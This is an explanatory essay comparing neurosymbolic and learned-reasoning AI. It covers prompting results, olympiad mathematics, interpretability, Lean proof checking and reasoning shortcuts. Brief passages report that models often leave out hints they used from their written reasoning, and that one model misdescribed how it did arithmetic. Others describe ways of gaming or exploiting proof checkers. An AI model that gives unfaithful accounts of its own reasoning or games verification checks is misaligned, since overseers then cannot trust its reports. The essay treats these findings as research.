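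Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3. Without examples, the model got about 77% of two-digit additions right. With one example, it got over 99% right. But even with dozens of examples, it got only about 9% of five-digit additions right, so it had not learned a rule that covers all numbers. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but the experiment shows both the method's appeal and why advocates of explicit rules distrusted it.

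Prompting also makes rules easy to change. In the digit task, a user can tell a pretrained model to "multiply the digits instead" without retraining it. Unlike an edit to a program, this instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the new rule every time.

Whether the method needs less data depends on which data one counts. The user supplies one example, but GPT-3 had already trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments. A hospital with 50 labelled scans needs to count only the new examples, because another organisation has paid for the pretraining. But a comparison of which design learns more from the same information has to include the pretraining data.

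*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with networks trained for a particular task. In both cases a network identified the concepts and an ordinary program derived the answer. The systems trained for the task were better on three of the five tasks, by 11 percentage points on adding five handwritten digits, 25 on evaluating handwritten formulas and 31 on identifying leaves. The pretrained models were better by 39 points on working out family relationships from a text and by 15 on questions about pictures of objects. Larger pretrained models generally did better, which narrowed the gaps where they were behind. The pretrained models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

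The same experiments also tested unfamiliar inputs. When Stein and colleagues added a little visual noise, which left the images easy to read, the trained systems lost 21 points of accuracy on one task and 11 on another. The pretrained models lost 6 on each. A noisy image is less likely to be unfamiliar to a model pretrained on millions of blurred, dark and badly framed photographs. A program did the reasoning in both systems, so these results support pretraining the concept extractor but don't show that the program was unnecessary.

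Broad training data can also make a test look like out-of-distribution generalisation when it isn't. If the pretraining data included similar noisy images, the model is working within its training distribution. Someone who needs a reliable camera system may not care about the difference, but it matters for inputs that nobody has collected. Sutton likewise told Patel that language models are a poor way to do science because nobody really knows what was in their training data. He added that gradient descent finds a solution to the training problems, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the method favours one that generalises well. Advocates of explicit rules could make the same argument, since their rules are meant to exclude solutions that generalise badly.

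Supporters of neurosymbolic AI can also cite *REASON* (2026), a paper on speeding up neurosymbolic systems. It reports that these systems consistently beat single language models of comparable size on reasoning, mathematics and question answering, and that small neurosymbolic systems can match much larger commercial models. This is a practical advantage for anyone with limited computing power. The result is consistent with Sutton's argument, because he accepts that built-in knowledge helps when computation is fixed and predicts that the advantage will disappear as computation grows.

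### Olympiad mathematics without a solver

Mathematics is a hard test for learned reasoning because one false step can invalidate a long proof. It is also the field where explicit rules would seem most necessary. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, scoring 28 out of 42 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days.

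A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model used a quite different method. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5 hours that contestants get, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. It explored several possible solutions in parallel before giving an answer. The olympiad's own coordinators graded the proofs, and the model scored 35 points for solving five problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model also scored 35, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

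In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points. The 2025 Gemini result is still the most informative for this debate, because Luong and Lockhart describe a method that worked entirely in ordinary language.

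The result undermines the claim that long, exact reasoning requires a separate symbolic layer. Belle and Marcus argued for such a layer partly because language models had failed at planning and exact procedures, yet Gemini constructed difficult multi-step proofs without one. But it had plenty of human help in the form of data, which is the kind of contribution Brooks wants people to count. Google trained it further on theorem-proving problems and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

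An olympiad also has only six problems, too few to measure the very low error rate needed by a system that makes millions of decisions. Sutton has another reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over. He tells Patel that working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, while the physical world has to be learned from experience. And not all of the year's mathematical results came from networks alone. A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, relying on Lean to check every step.

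### Auditing a network without a reasoning layer

The olympiad graders didn't need to know how Gemini found its proofs, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. A driverless car produces no such document when it brakes. Someone who wants to know why a network made a decision can study its internal computation, as interpretability researchers do, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

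Interpretability researchers look for parts of a network that respond to a recognisable concept, and for circuits, which are groups of parts that together carry out a step of the computation. Because the original parts are hard to understand, they sometimes train a replacement model that imitates the network using components that are easier to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1.

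This is a success for interpretability and a reason to be cautious about a model's own explanations. But Lindsey and colleagues gained a satisfying understanding of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a replacement model can differ from the network it imitates.

Written reasoning is much easier to read, but it may not faithfully explain how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but an auditor can't assume that the written reasons are complete. In late 2026, Marra and colleagues still described circuits and replacement models as a complement to an explicit reasoning layer,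 useful for investigating how a network produced its symbols.

Supporters of learned reasoning can reply that explicit systems have the same problem, though it is less obvious. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an essay posted on AI safety forums, considers a diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would leave the mathematics unchanged, but a reader could no longer tell what the system was about. The essay concludes that the diagram seems easy to understand mostly because of its labels. Finding out whether a variable labelled "tree" tracks trees is the same problem as finding out whether a neuron does, and a reassuring name may discourage people from checking.

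This is a good objection to trusting names, but the essay's title goes too far. A commenter on the essay points out that a model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000. In the digit task, an auditor can test ten concepts against a few hundred labelled images and read the addition rule in a minute. This advantage shrinks as systems grow. The commenter expects a probabilistic model with the abilities of an advanced AI to have billions of unlabelled parts that a computer inferred from data, and nobody could read them either.

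The Riemann proof is an extreme case of explicit but unreadable symbols, because a computer can confirm every step but no one can follow the whole argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the attempt to turn it into ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

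Some participants in these forums argue that neurosymbolic AI deserves no special place in safety research, because nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. A small system with handwritten rules is easy to audit but can't do what a large language model does. To match the language model, it would have to learn most of its structure, which would make it just as opaque. Even if someone found a safer design, its developers would have to catch up with companies that have invested enormous sums in deep learning, or persuade them to switch.

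The argument is persuasive about general-purpose systems, although it rests partly on a lack of research, which some who accept the argument think is a mistake. It is weaker for narrow tasks. For example, a shield that keeps a robot arm out of a marked area can improve safety without understanding the world, as long as the robot's sensors work.

### Why exact reasoning is expensive

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, *Scientific American* reports. Taken literally, this is wrong, as DeepProbLog and abductive learning show. Marra and colleagues describe another method, I-MLE, which runs a solver several times with slightly altered inputs and compares the solutions to estimate how to adjust the network.

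The computation required is a more serious objection, because DeepProbLog sums over combinations of concepts, and their number grows exponentially. Two images of digits have 100 combinations, but the eight images in a pair of four-digit numbers have 100 million. A scene with 100 yes-or-no concepts has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to list. Training makes this worse by repeating the calculation many times for every example.

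A program can sometimes avoid listing every combination. To add five digits, it can record only the probability of each possible running total, which takes 940 multiplications instead of going through 100,000 combinations. Arithmetic circuits save work in a similar way, by calculating shared parts once. But some sets of rules lack the structure this requires, and a circuit that grows exponentially can take too much time or memory to build.

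There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Exact probabilistic reasoning of this kind is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard"), meaning that it is at least as difficult as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. To see the connection, suppose that a formula has *n* independent yes-or-no concepts, each with a probability of one half. Every combination then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so

number of solutions = 2ⁿ × P(formula is true).

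For "there is a pedestrian or a red light", multiplying the probability, 0.75, by the four possible combinations gives three solutions. A fast way to calculate such probabilities would therefore also be a fast way to count solutions, and nobody knows one that works for all formulas. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, which is itself a famously difficult problem.

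A neural network produces an answer in a predictable amount of time, however complicated the task's rules are. But if the problem is computationally hard, a fast network will usually give only an approximate answer, and neurosymbolic systems can approximate too.

Scallop's shortcut, called top-*k* proofs, keeps only the *k* most probable derivations. It works well once the network is fairly confident, but early in training it can discard the right answer. An untrained network might give every digit a probability of 0.1. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, each with a probability of 0.01, so the true probability of that sum is 0.10. With *k* = 3, Scallop counts only three of those pairs, for a total of 0.03, and the other seven contribute nothing to that training step.

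Sampling avoids a fixed cut-off by drawing combinations at random. The simplest version draws them from the network's probabilities and checks which ones give the right answer. This can be very slow when right answers are rare. If five digits sum to 45, for example, all of them must be 9s, and an untrained network would need 100,000 draws on average to hit that combination. EXAL instead samples combinations that give the known answer and reweights them. Another method, IndeCateR, reduces the random variation in the estimated gradient without biasing it.

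Certified bounds show how far off an unfinished calculation could be. In the earlier example with digits from 0 to 2, suppose the system has checked only the four most probable pairs. One of them, 1 + 2, gives a sum of 3 and has a probability of 0.35. The other three give different sums and have a combined probability of 0.45. The unchecked pairs account for the remaining 0.20, so the probability that the sum is 3 must lie between 0.35 and 0.55. The exact value is 0.41. The system can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough or when it runs out of time, but on hard problems the range may still be too wide to be useful.

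KLay makes arithmetic circuits faster to evaluate on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks. GPUs are fast at doing many similar calculations at once, but arithmetic circuits tend to have an irregular structure, so KLay rearranges them into layers that a GPU can evaluate in parallel. The circuit still has to be built first, and it can still be exponentially large.

A-NeSI goes furthest towards letting a network learn the reasoning. It uses the symbolic program to generate examples and trains a neural network on them to predict the results of probabilistic reasoning. The trained network can then answer repeated queries quickly. The program still defines what counts as correct, but the network does much of the reasoning, and its accuracy on the task has to be checked by experiment.

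## The case for joining pretrained models to programs and proof checkers

In A-NeSI, a network takes over most of the reasoning. Other researchers instead keep a program for the reasoning and replace the specially trained concept extractor with a pretrained model, which needs instructions but no further training. In some versions, the model also writes the program. Stein and colleagues call this approach neurosymbolic prompting and argue that it keeps the readable symbols and exact rules while avoiding the hardest part of the older designs, learning concepts from final answers alone.

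### How neurosymbolic prompting works

Suppose the task is to add five handwritten digits. The developer decides which concepts the program needs, here the digits 0 to 9, and writes a prompt describing the input, listing the permitted answers and giving a few worked examples. Stein and colleagues used five for digits. The system sends each image to the pretrained model with this prompt, extracts the digit the model writes after "FINAL ANSWER", and passes all five digits to an ordinary program, which adds them.

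The model's parameters never change, so no gradient has to pass through the program, and the system doesn't have to sum over the 100,000 possible combinations of digits. The drawback is that the model gives only one reading of each image. If a smudged digit is probably a 1 but possibly a 7, DeepProbLog keeps both readings and their probabilities, whereas a prompted model writes "1" and the program treats that as certain.

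Other tasks need several prompts. To identify a plant from a photograph of a leaf, Stein and colleagues asked the model separately about the leaf's edge (six options, such as "lobed"), its shape (five options) and its texture (four). A decision tree from a plant database then determined the species from the three answers.

The intermediate answers help locate errors. In one test, the system was asked what a green cylinder was made of and answered "rubber" instead of "metal". The list of symbols showed that the program had worked properly and the model had misjudged the cylinder. If the model had answered directly, there would have been no list to check, and any explanation it wrote might not have reflected how it reached its answer.

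### What lay behind the trained systems' lead

Stein and colleagues published their comparison of trained and prompted systems in May 2025. The trained systems were Scallop and ISED, a method that trains a network through a program without requiring access to the program's internals. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025. This table shows the best trained result and the best prompted result.

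| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits (Sum5) | 97.5% (Scallop) | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Evaluating a handwritten formula (HWF5) | 96.6% (Scallop) | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Identifying a plant from a leaf (Leaf) | 82.3% (ISED) | 50.9% (GPT-4o) |
| Working out a family relationship from a text (CLUTRR) | 40.0% (Scallop) | 79.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
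| Answering questions about pictures of objects (CLEVR) | 75.0% (Scallop) | 90.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |

The gap on the digit task is smaller when measured per digit than per sum. If errors on separate digits are independent and never cancel out, a system that gets 86% of the sums right reads about 97% of single digits correctly, compared with 99.5% for Scallop. A newer model would need only a small improvement per digit to catch up. On formulas, the result depended heavily on the choice of model, since the second-best prompted model got only 25% right.

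Adding 3% random noise to the images hurt the trained systems more than the prompted ones. The trained systems still did better on formulas and leaves, but on the five-digit sums the trained system fell below the prompted one.

Stein and colleagues also checked whether Scallop's trained networks had identified the correct symbols in the cases that Scallop got right and prompted Gemini got wrong. They had done so in none of these cases for family relationships, 16% for leaves and 14% for pictures of objects. In one family story, Gemini extracted the correct relationships, but the program's rules were incomplete and couldn't derive an answer from them. Scallop's network wrongly reported that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program used this false fact to reach the right answer.

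The leaf photographs came without labels for edge, shape or texture, so the 16% figure relies on human judgement. Stein and colleagues hired ten people online and asked each about 45 features on which Scallop and Gemini disagreed, 15 of each kind. The respondents judged Scallop wrong in 58.8% of cases for edges, 60.0% for shapes and 46.7% for textures. They often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 for edges, 0.34 for shapes and 0.05 for textures.

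The texture figure is nearly worthless, because people evidently can't judge texture from these photographs. The other two are better evidence, although the respondents didn't have to know botany and a network might detect fine teeth on a leaf's edge that they missed. The sample is also biased because it includes only questions that Gemini got wrong, so it doesn't show how often Scallop's symbols are wrong in general.

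Even so, the check makes the trained systems' lead less impressive. If Scallop names the right species but reports a toothed edge that nobody can see, its accuracy goes up and its record misleads an auditor. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, except that the program may be wrong, so that only wrong symbols lead to the right answer. A prompted model isn't pushed towards wrong symbols in this way, because it never learns which symbols would produce the answer in the training data. Its failures are more likely to reveal a bad program, such as a decision tree that relies on features a photograph doesn't show.

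For specialised fields that rarely appear in the pretraining data, Stein and colleagues would train the pretrained model further on whatever examples exist instead of relying on prompting. They also see a use for small specialised models where computing power is limited.

### Letting the model write the program

If pretrained models can identify the symbols, they might also be able to do the reasoning. Stein and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which either passed its symbols to a program or reasoned step by step in words. As the family questions required more steps, accuracy stayed high with the program but was lower without it. Newer models reason much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the program's advantage on questions this simple may have shrunk.

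A more lasting disadvantage of handwritten programs is that someone has to write a new one for every kind of question. Stein and colleagues consider how to choose the symbols and program the main unsolved problem. One solution is to have the model write the code and an interpreter run it, as ChatGPT and Gemini can do. When Stein and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, it correctly calculated Cohen's kappa from a data file but wrote the wrong code for a question about a picture. Other systems translate word problems into constraints and pass them to a solver.

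This removes the handwritten rules and the assurance that came from having an expert write them. If the model writes a multiplication sign where the question requires addition, the interpreter will compute the product exactly and give no warning. A person could read the code and notice the mistake, but that becomes impractical when a model writes thousands of lines. A proof checker can reject such mistakes if someone has first stated precisely what the result should be.

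### What a proof checker leaves for people to read

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. In the proof checker Lean, the statement could look like this:

`theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) (hn : n > 2) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next four brackets contain the conditions, and the conclusion follows the last colon. A proof of any length can come after this line. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that applies the rules of logic, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

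An auditor therefore needs to read the statement and the definitions behind it carefully, but not the proof. If someone had typed `a < 0` instead of `a > 0`, the conditions could never hold, because no natural number is less than 0, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a theorem that applies to no numbers. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement someone intended. The auditor can't rely on a statement's name either, because anyone can call a complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, whatever it says, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out.

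An auditor also has to check what the proof assumes. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which are statements accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a joke proof that displayed Lean's usual check marks, but the list of axioms showed that it relied on an extra one.

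The guide recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to cheat. A person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. Comparator can also run the proof through several independently written kernels.

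The kernels can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note from July, describes a bug that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept any theorem, even with comparator. An independent kernel called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single false proof could exploit both. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a repository containing an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean and a week-old version of nanoda. The developers produced a fix within an hour of the report. Such bugs are a reason to use up-to-date kernels written by different people. People still don't need to read every proof, because fixing a kernel protects all the proofs checked with it afterwards.

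### Fermat's Last Theorem and the "enormous theorem"

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for the 2024 olympiad, used Lean to train its network as well as to check its proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network learns from its own attempts at proofs. Lean checks each attempt, which provides a reliable reward without human grading. AlphaProof still needed specialised training, even though its network was joined to a proof checker.

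More recent systems often avoid extra training. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) connects Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, to tools for working with Lean. Its developers can replace the underlying language model with a better one without training anything.

In *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Anthropic reports using a general-purpose model in a similar way to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The mathematician Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in his first version and he spent a year repairing it. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of his argument into Lean in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines.

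A companion paper, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, apart from occasional encouragement and comments on priorities. The agents divided the argument into smaller theorems, and other agents usually checked that each one was true before any agent tried to prove it. These reviews caught several false statements but weren't reliable. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent found that it had approved a false lemma because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.

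Such a project needs a checker because its final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all were correct would be only about 5%. Lean rejects a faulty proof however plausible it looks, so the agents could make many mistakes and still end with a correct proof.

During the run, the agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the theorems its proof relied on. Afterwards, the team rebuilt everything as a single project and confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms. Comparator verified the statement and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, and nanoda also accepted the proof.

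The proof is much less useful to someone who wants to understand the theorem. In an assessment quoted by Anthropic, Claude called it "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic published it without comments, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the project. As with the Riemann proof, people can establish that the theorem is true without being able to follow the argument.

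In October 2026, the company Axiom Math did the same for a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

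The project also audited the published mathematics. Most of the errors it found were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for it and used a different route. Experts had relied on this literature for decades, so the checker evidently improved on human review.

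The classification also gives an auditor more to read than Fermat's Last Theorem does. Its list has 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual exceptions, and Lean requires an exact definition of each. An error in one definition could change the theorem's meaning without invalidating the proof.

Computer-written mathematics can be readable. In November, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, permanent tags link each Lean declaration to the original text, so a mathematician can compare the two.

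### Where nobody has a formal specification

Mathematics suits proof checkers because people can define exactly what they want, a valid proof of a particular statement, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Few other tasks have both advantages. For example, nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A proof checker could verify that a car always brakes when its concept extractor reports a pedestrian, but it couldn't verify that the report was true.

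Software is an intermediate case, because programmers can specify some properties of a program exactly but may forget others. Ten AI agents built a file-compression library called lean-zip and proved properties of it in Lean. Kiran Gopinathan examined the library in *Who watches the watchers* and found two bugs, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One was in a part of the library that nobody had written a specification for, and it could make the program crash or hang. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which was assumed to be correct in the proofs.

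A specification can also be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. The documentation for comparator on Lean's package site gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The challenger leaves a blank for the answer and asks for a proof that the answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. A contestant can fill the blank with the hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The submission then passes every formal check without settling whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

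Where full certification isn't feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest certifying individual components, bounding the probability of failure, or giving guarantees that apply only under stated operating conditions. For example, a hospital could prove that its dosing program never exceeds the maximum dose for the weight entered, and rely on ordinary tests and staff to check the weight.

If a language model writes the specification, someone still has to check it. When a model translates a tax rule from English into Lean, the proof checker can verify everything that follows from the translation, but not whether the translation matches the law. Comparing the two may be much less work than checking every tax return, and this is the realistic benefit of proof checkers outside mathematics.

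### Whether a language model with a code interpreter counts

Both sides of the older debate want credit for these results. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) counted the olympiad systems as successes for neurosymbolic AI. A year later, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he did the same with two language models that can run code.

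The Decoder's *AI math olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* reports that the DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen, by contrast, sees systems like AlphaProof as part of an older approach, in which a network merely assists an exact solver, and thinks the field is moving away from it. He also says neurosymbolic researchers believe that only pure symbol manipulation is real intelligence. Marcus doesn't hold that position, since his essay quotes him as saying "We actually need both approaches".

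Part of the dispute is about what "neurosymbolic" means. If a neurosymbolic system is one in which a neural network and explicit symbolic reasoning both contribute to the output, then a language model qualifies when it runs a program and bases its answer on the result, but not when it answers without running anything. Most researchers who have addressed the question accept a definition about this broad. Stein and colleagues count code execution in ChatGPT and Gemini, Marra and colleagues count AlphaProof and language models connected to Lean, and Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church".

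Within this broad definition, the arrangement of the parts matters. Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, express two arrangements as formulas, in which *f* is a network, *g* is a symbolic program, and *x* and *z* are inputs:

- Symbolic[Neuro]: answer = *g*(*x*, *f*(*z*))
- Neuro[Symbolic]: answer = *f*(*x*, *g*(*z*))

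The system in the leaf task is Symbolic[Neuro] because the program comes last and every answer has to pass through its rules. A chatbot with a code interpreter is Neuro[Symbolic]. The network controls whether any code runs and writes the final answer, so it can misreport a correct result. An agent working with Lean revises its proof after each error message, but the user can reject any final proof that Lean doesn't verify. This gives the user much of the assurance that a Symbolic[Neuro] system provides.

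A narrower definition would require that people write the rules in advance and that the system apply them to every answer. DeepProbLog would then count as neurosymbolic, but a chatbot with an interpreter wouldn't. No experiment can show which definition is right, but the broad one has the disadvantage of covering almost any current AI product that can run code.

The choice of definition affects who can claim the successes, but not what they are evidence for. The Fermat proof supports Marcus's view that explicit symbols are valuable, because Lean made a chain of 29,511 theorems trustworthy. It also fits Sutton's argument, because a general-purpose model learned to write proofs without anyone programming it with strategies for number theory. Lean's rules define a valid proof, much as the rules of chess define a legal move.

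The Fermat proof is not evidence that a system like DeepProbLog needs fewer training examples, because Claude had already learned from an enormous amount of text. It also does not show that a network can learn the right meaning for "red light", because everything in the proof was symbolic from the start. Advocates who use the broad definition to count the proof as neurosymbolic still need separate experiments to support these two claims.

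## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI programs that seemed to understand things because of the names in them. If a researcher called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", readers would assume the program understood before anyone had shown that it did. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his warning that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". A fuller quotation in *wishful mnemonics* (2023) includes his advice to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it performs part of understanding. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists such "wishful mnemonics" as one of the three mistakes that McDermott's paper focused on.

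The same criticism applies to the concepts in a neurosymbolic system. In an ordinary logic program, a person enters the fact that there is a red light, so the symbol means what that person meant by it. In label-only training, the programmer names one of the network's outputs "red light", but training checks only the final answer, not whether that output responds to red lights. If it responds to something else, an auditor will read a false record, and a rule that uses the output may fail in a new setting.

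### Stopping for the wrong reason

Marconato and colleagues give an example of a reasoning shortcut in which a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network learns to report "red light" for both. The car still stops whenever it should, so training does not correct the mistake.

The problem appears when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road.

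| On the road | Concepts the network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though its rules are right and its reasoning layer applies them correctly. No amount of testing the car on ordinary roads would have revealed the problem, because the car's answers were right in all four situations.

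But the car's explanations were already wrong. An engineer who asked why it had stopped for a pedestrian would have read that it had detected a red light. A formal proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" output is active would also be worthless, because that output is never active.

Further training can spread the error. If the developers add stop signs as a new concept and a rule that the car must stop for them, the network may also learn to confuse stop signs with red lights.

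Some shortcuts do no harm. If a car only needs to stop at the right times, it doesn't matter what its concepts mean. Marconato and colleagues describe a simulated agent that must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. The agent can swap the two names and still make no mistakes on this task, but the swap can make it fail another task that requires only the gem.

### Counting the readings that fit

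In the digit task, many different readings of the images can fit the same training examples. Suppose there are only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the network classifies each image separately. It can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as whatever brings the total to 9, which gives 10 possibilities. It can read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which gives 6 possibilities and fixes its reading of the 2. Altogether, 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the data, and only one is the intended reading. In one of the others, the network reads the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4.

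A third example, 4 + 2 = 6, connects the two sums. The value given to the 2 now determines the values of the other digits, and it can be anything from 0 to 5, so 6 readings remain. A fourth example, 2 + 2 = 4, leaves only the intended one. A million more pictures of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would not have ruled out any of the original 60 readings.

For the car, even the best choice of examples can't rule out every shortcut. Only an empty road with no red light means "go", so the network must read that situation correctly. The other three situations all mean "stop", so the network can read each of them as any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings that fit the examples, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

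In general, if *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, each can be read as any of the *M*, which gives *M^M* possible readings. Multiplying these numbers across all the answers gives the total. Marconato and colleagues also consider a version with green lights, in which the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 readings fit. Both totals assume that the training data contain every combination.

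These numbers show which solutions fit the data, but not which one a network will learn. A network might favour the intended reading for reasons unrelated to the rules. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to judge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but researchers have found them in many benchmark experiments. Networks often merge several concepts into one, as in the car example.

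### What unlimited data cannot settle

Suppose that two different combinations of concepts, *a* and *b*, lead to the same answer. Take a perfect concept extractor and alter it so that it reports *b* whenever it should report *a*. None of the final answers change, so the loss stays the same on any number of examples. If *f\** is the perfect extractor, *f* the altered one and β the rules, then

β(*f*(*x*)) = β(*f\**(*x*)) for every input *x*, although *f* ≠ *f\**.

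When the rules map several combinations of concepts to the same answer, even unlimited data labelled only with final answers cannot guarantee that the network learns the right concepts. This non-identifiability of the concept extractor is the central theoretical result on reasoning shortcuts.

The result assumes that the answers depend on the inputs only through the concepts, and that the system's rules are the ones that produced the answers. It also assumes that the network could learn any function from inputs to concepts. The method for counting shortcuts assumes that every input has exactly one correct set of concepts, and that every set of concepts has exactly one answer. A photograph too dark to show whether there is a pedestrian would violate this.

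The most useful assumption to break is that the network could learn any function. In the standard digit task, the same network reads each image separately, so its reading of one digit can't depend on the other. The ten doubles, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, have ten different sums, so a training set that includes all of them rules out shortcuts, even though many pairs of digits share a sum. If one network read both images together, it could read each of the ten pairs that add up to 9 as any of those ten pairs and still get the sum right, which allows 10¹⁰ mappings for that sum alone.

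Marconato and colleagues review a theorem that extends this to other tasks. It applies when one network reads each of *k* images separately and no two concepts give the same answer when each is repeated *k* times. As answer errors fall to zero, so do concept errors, but possibly much more slowly, because the upper bound on the concept error rate is proportional to the *k*th root of the answer error rate. With two images, cutting answer errors by a factor of 100 lowers that bound only by a factor of 10.

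The theorem doesn't cover a task in which the system is given two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and has to say whether the digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every answer right, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

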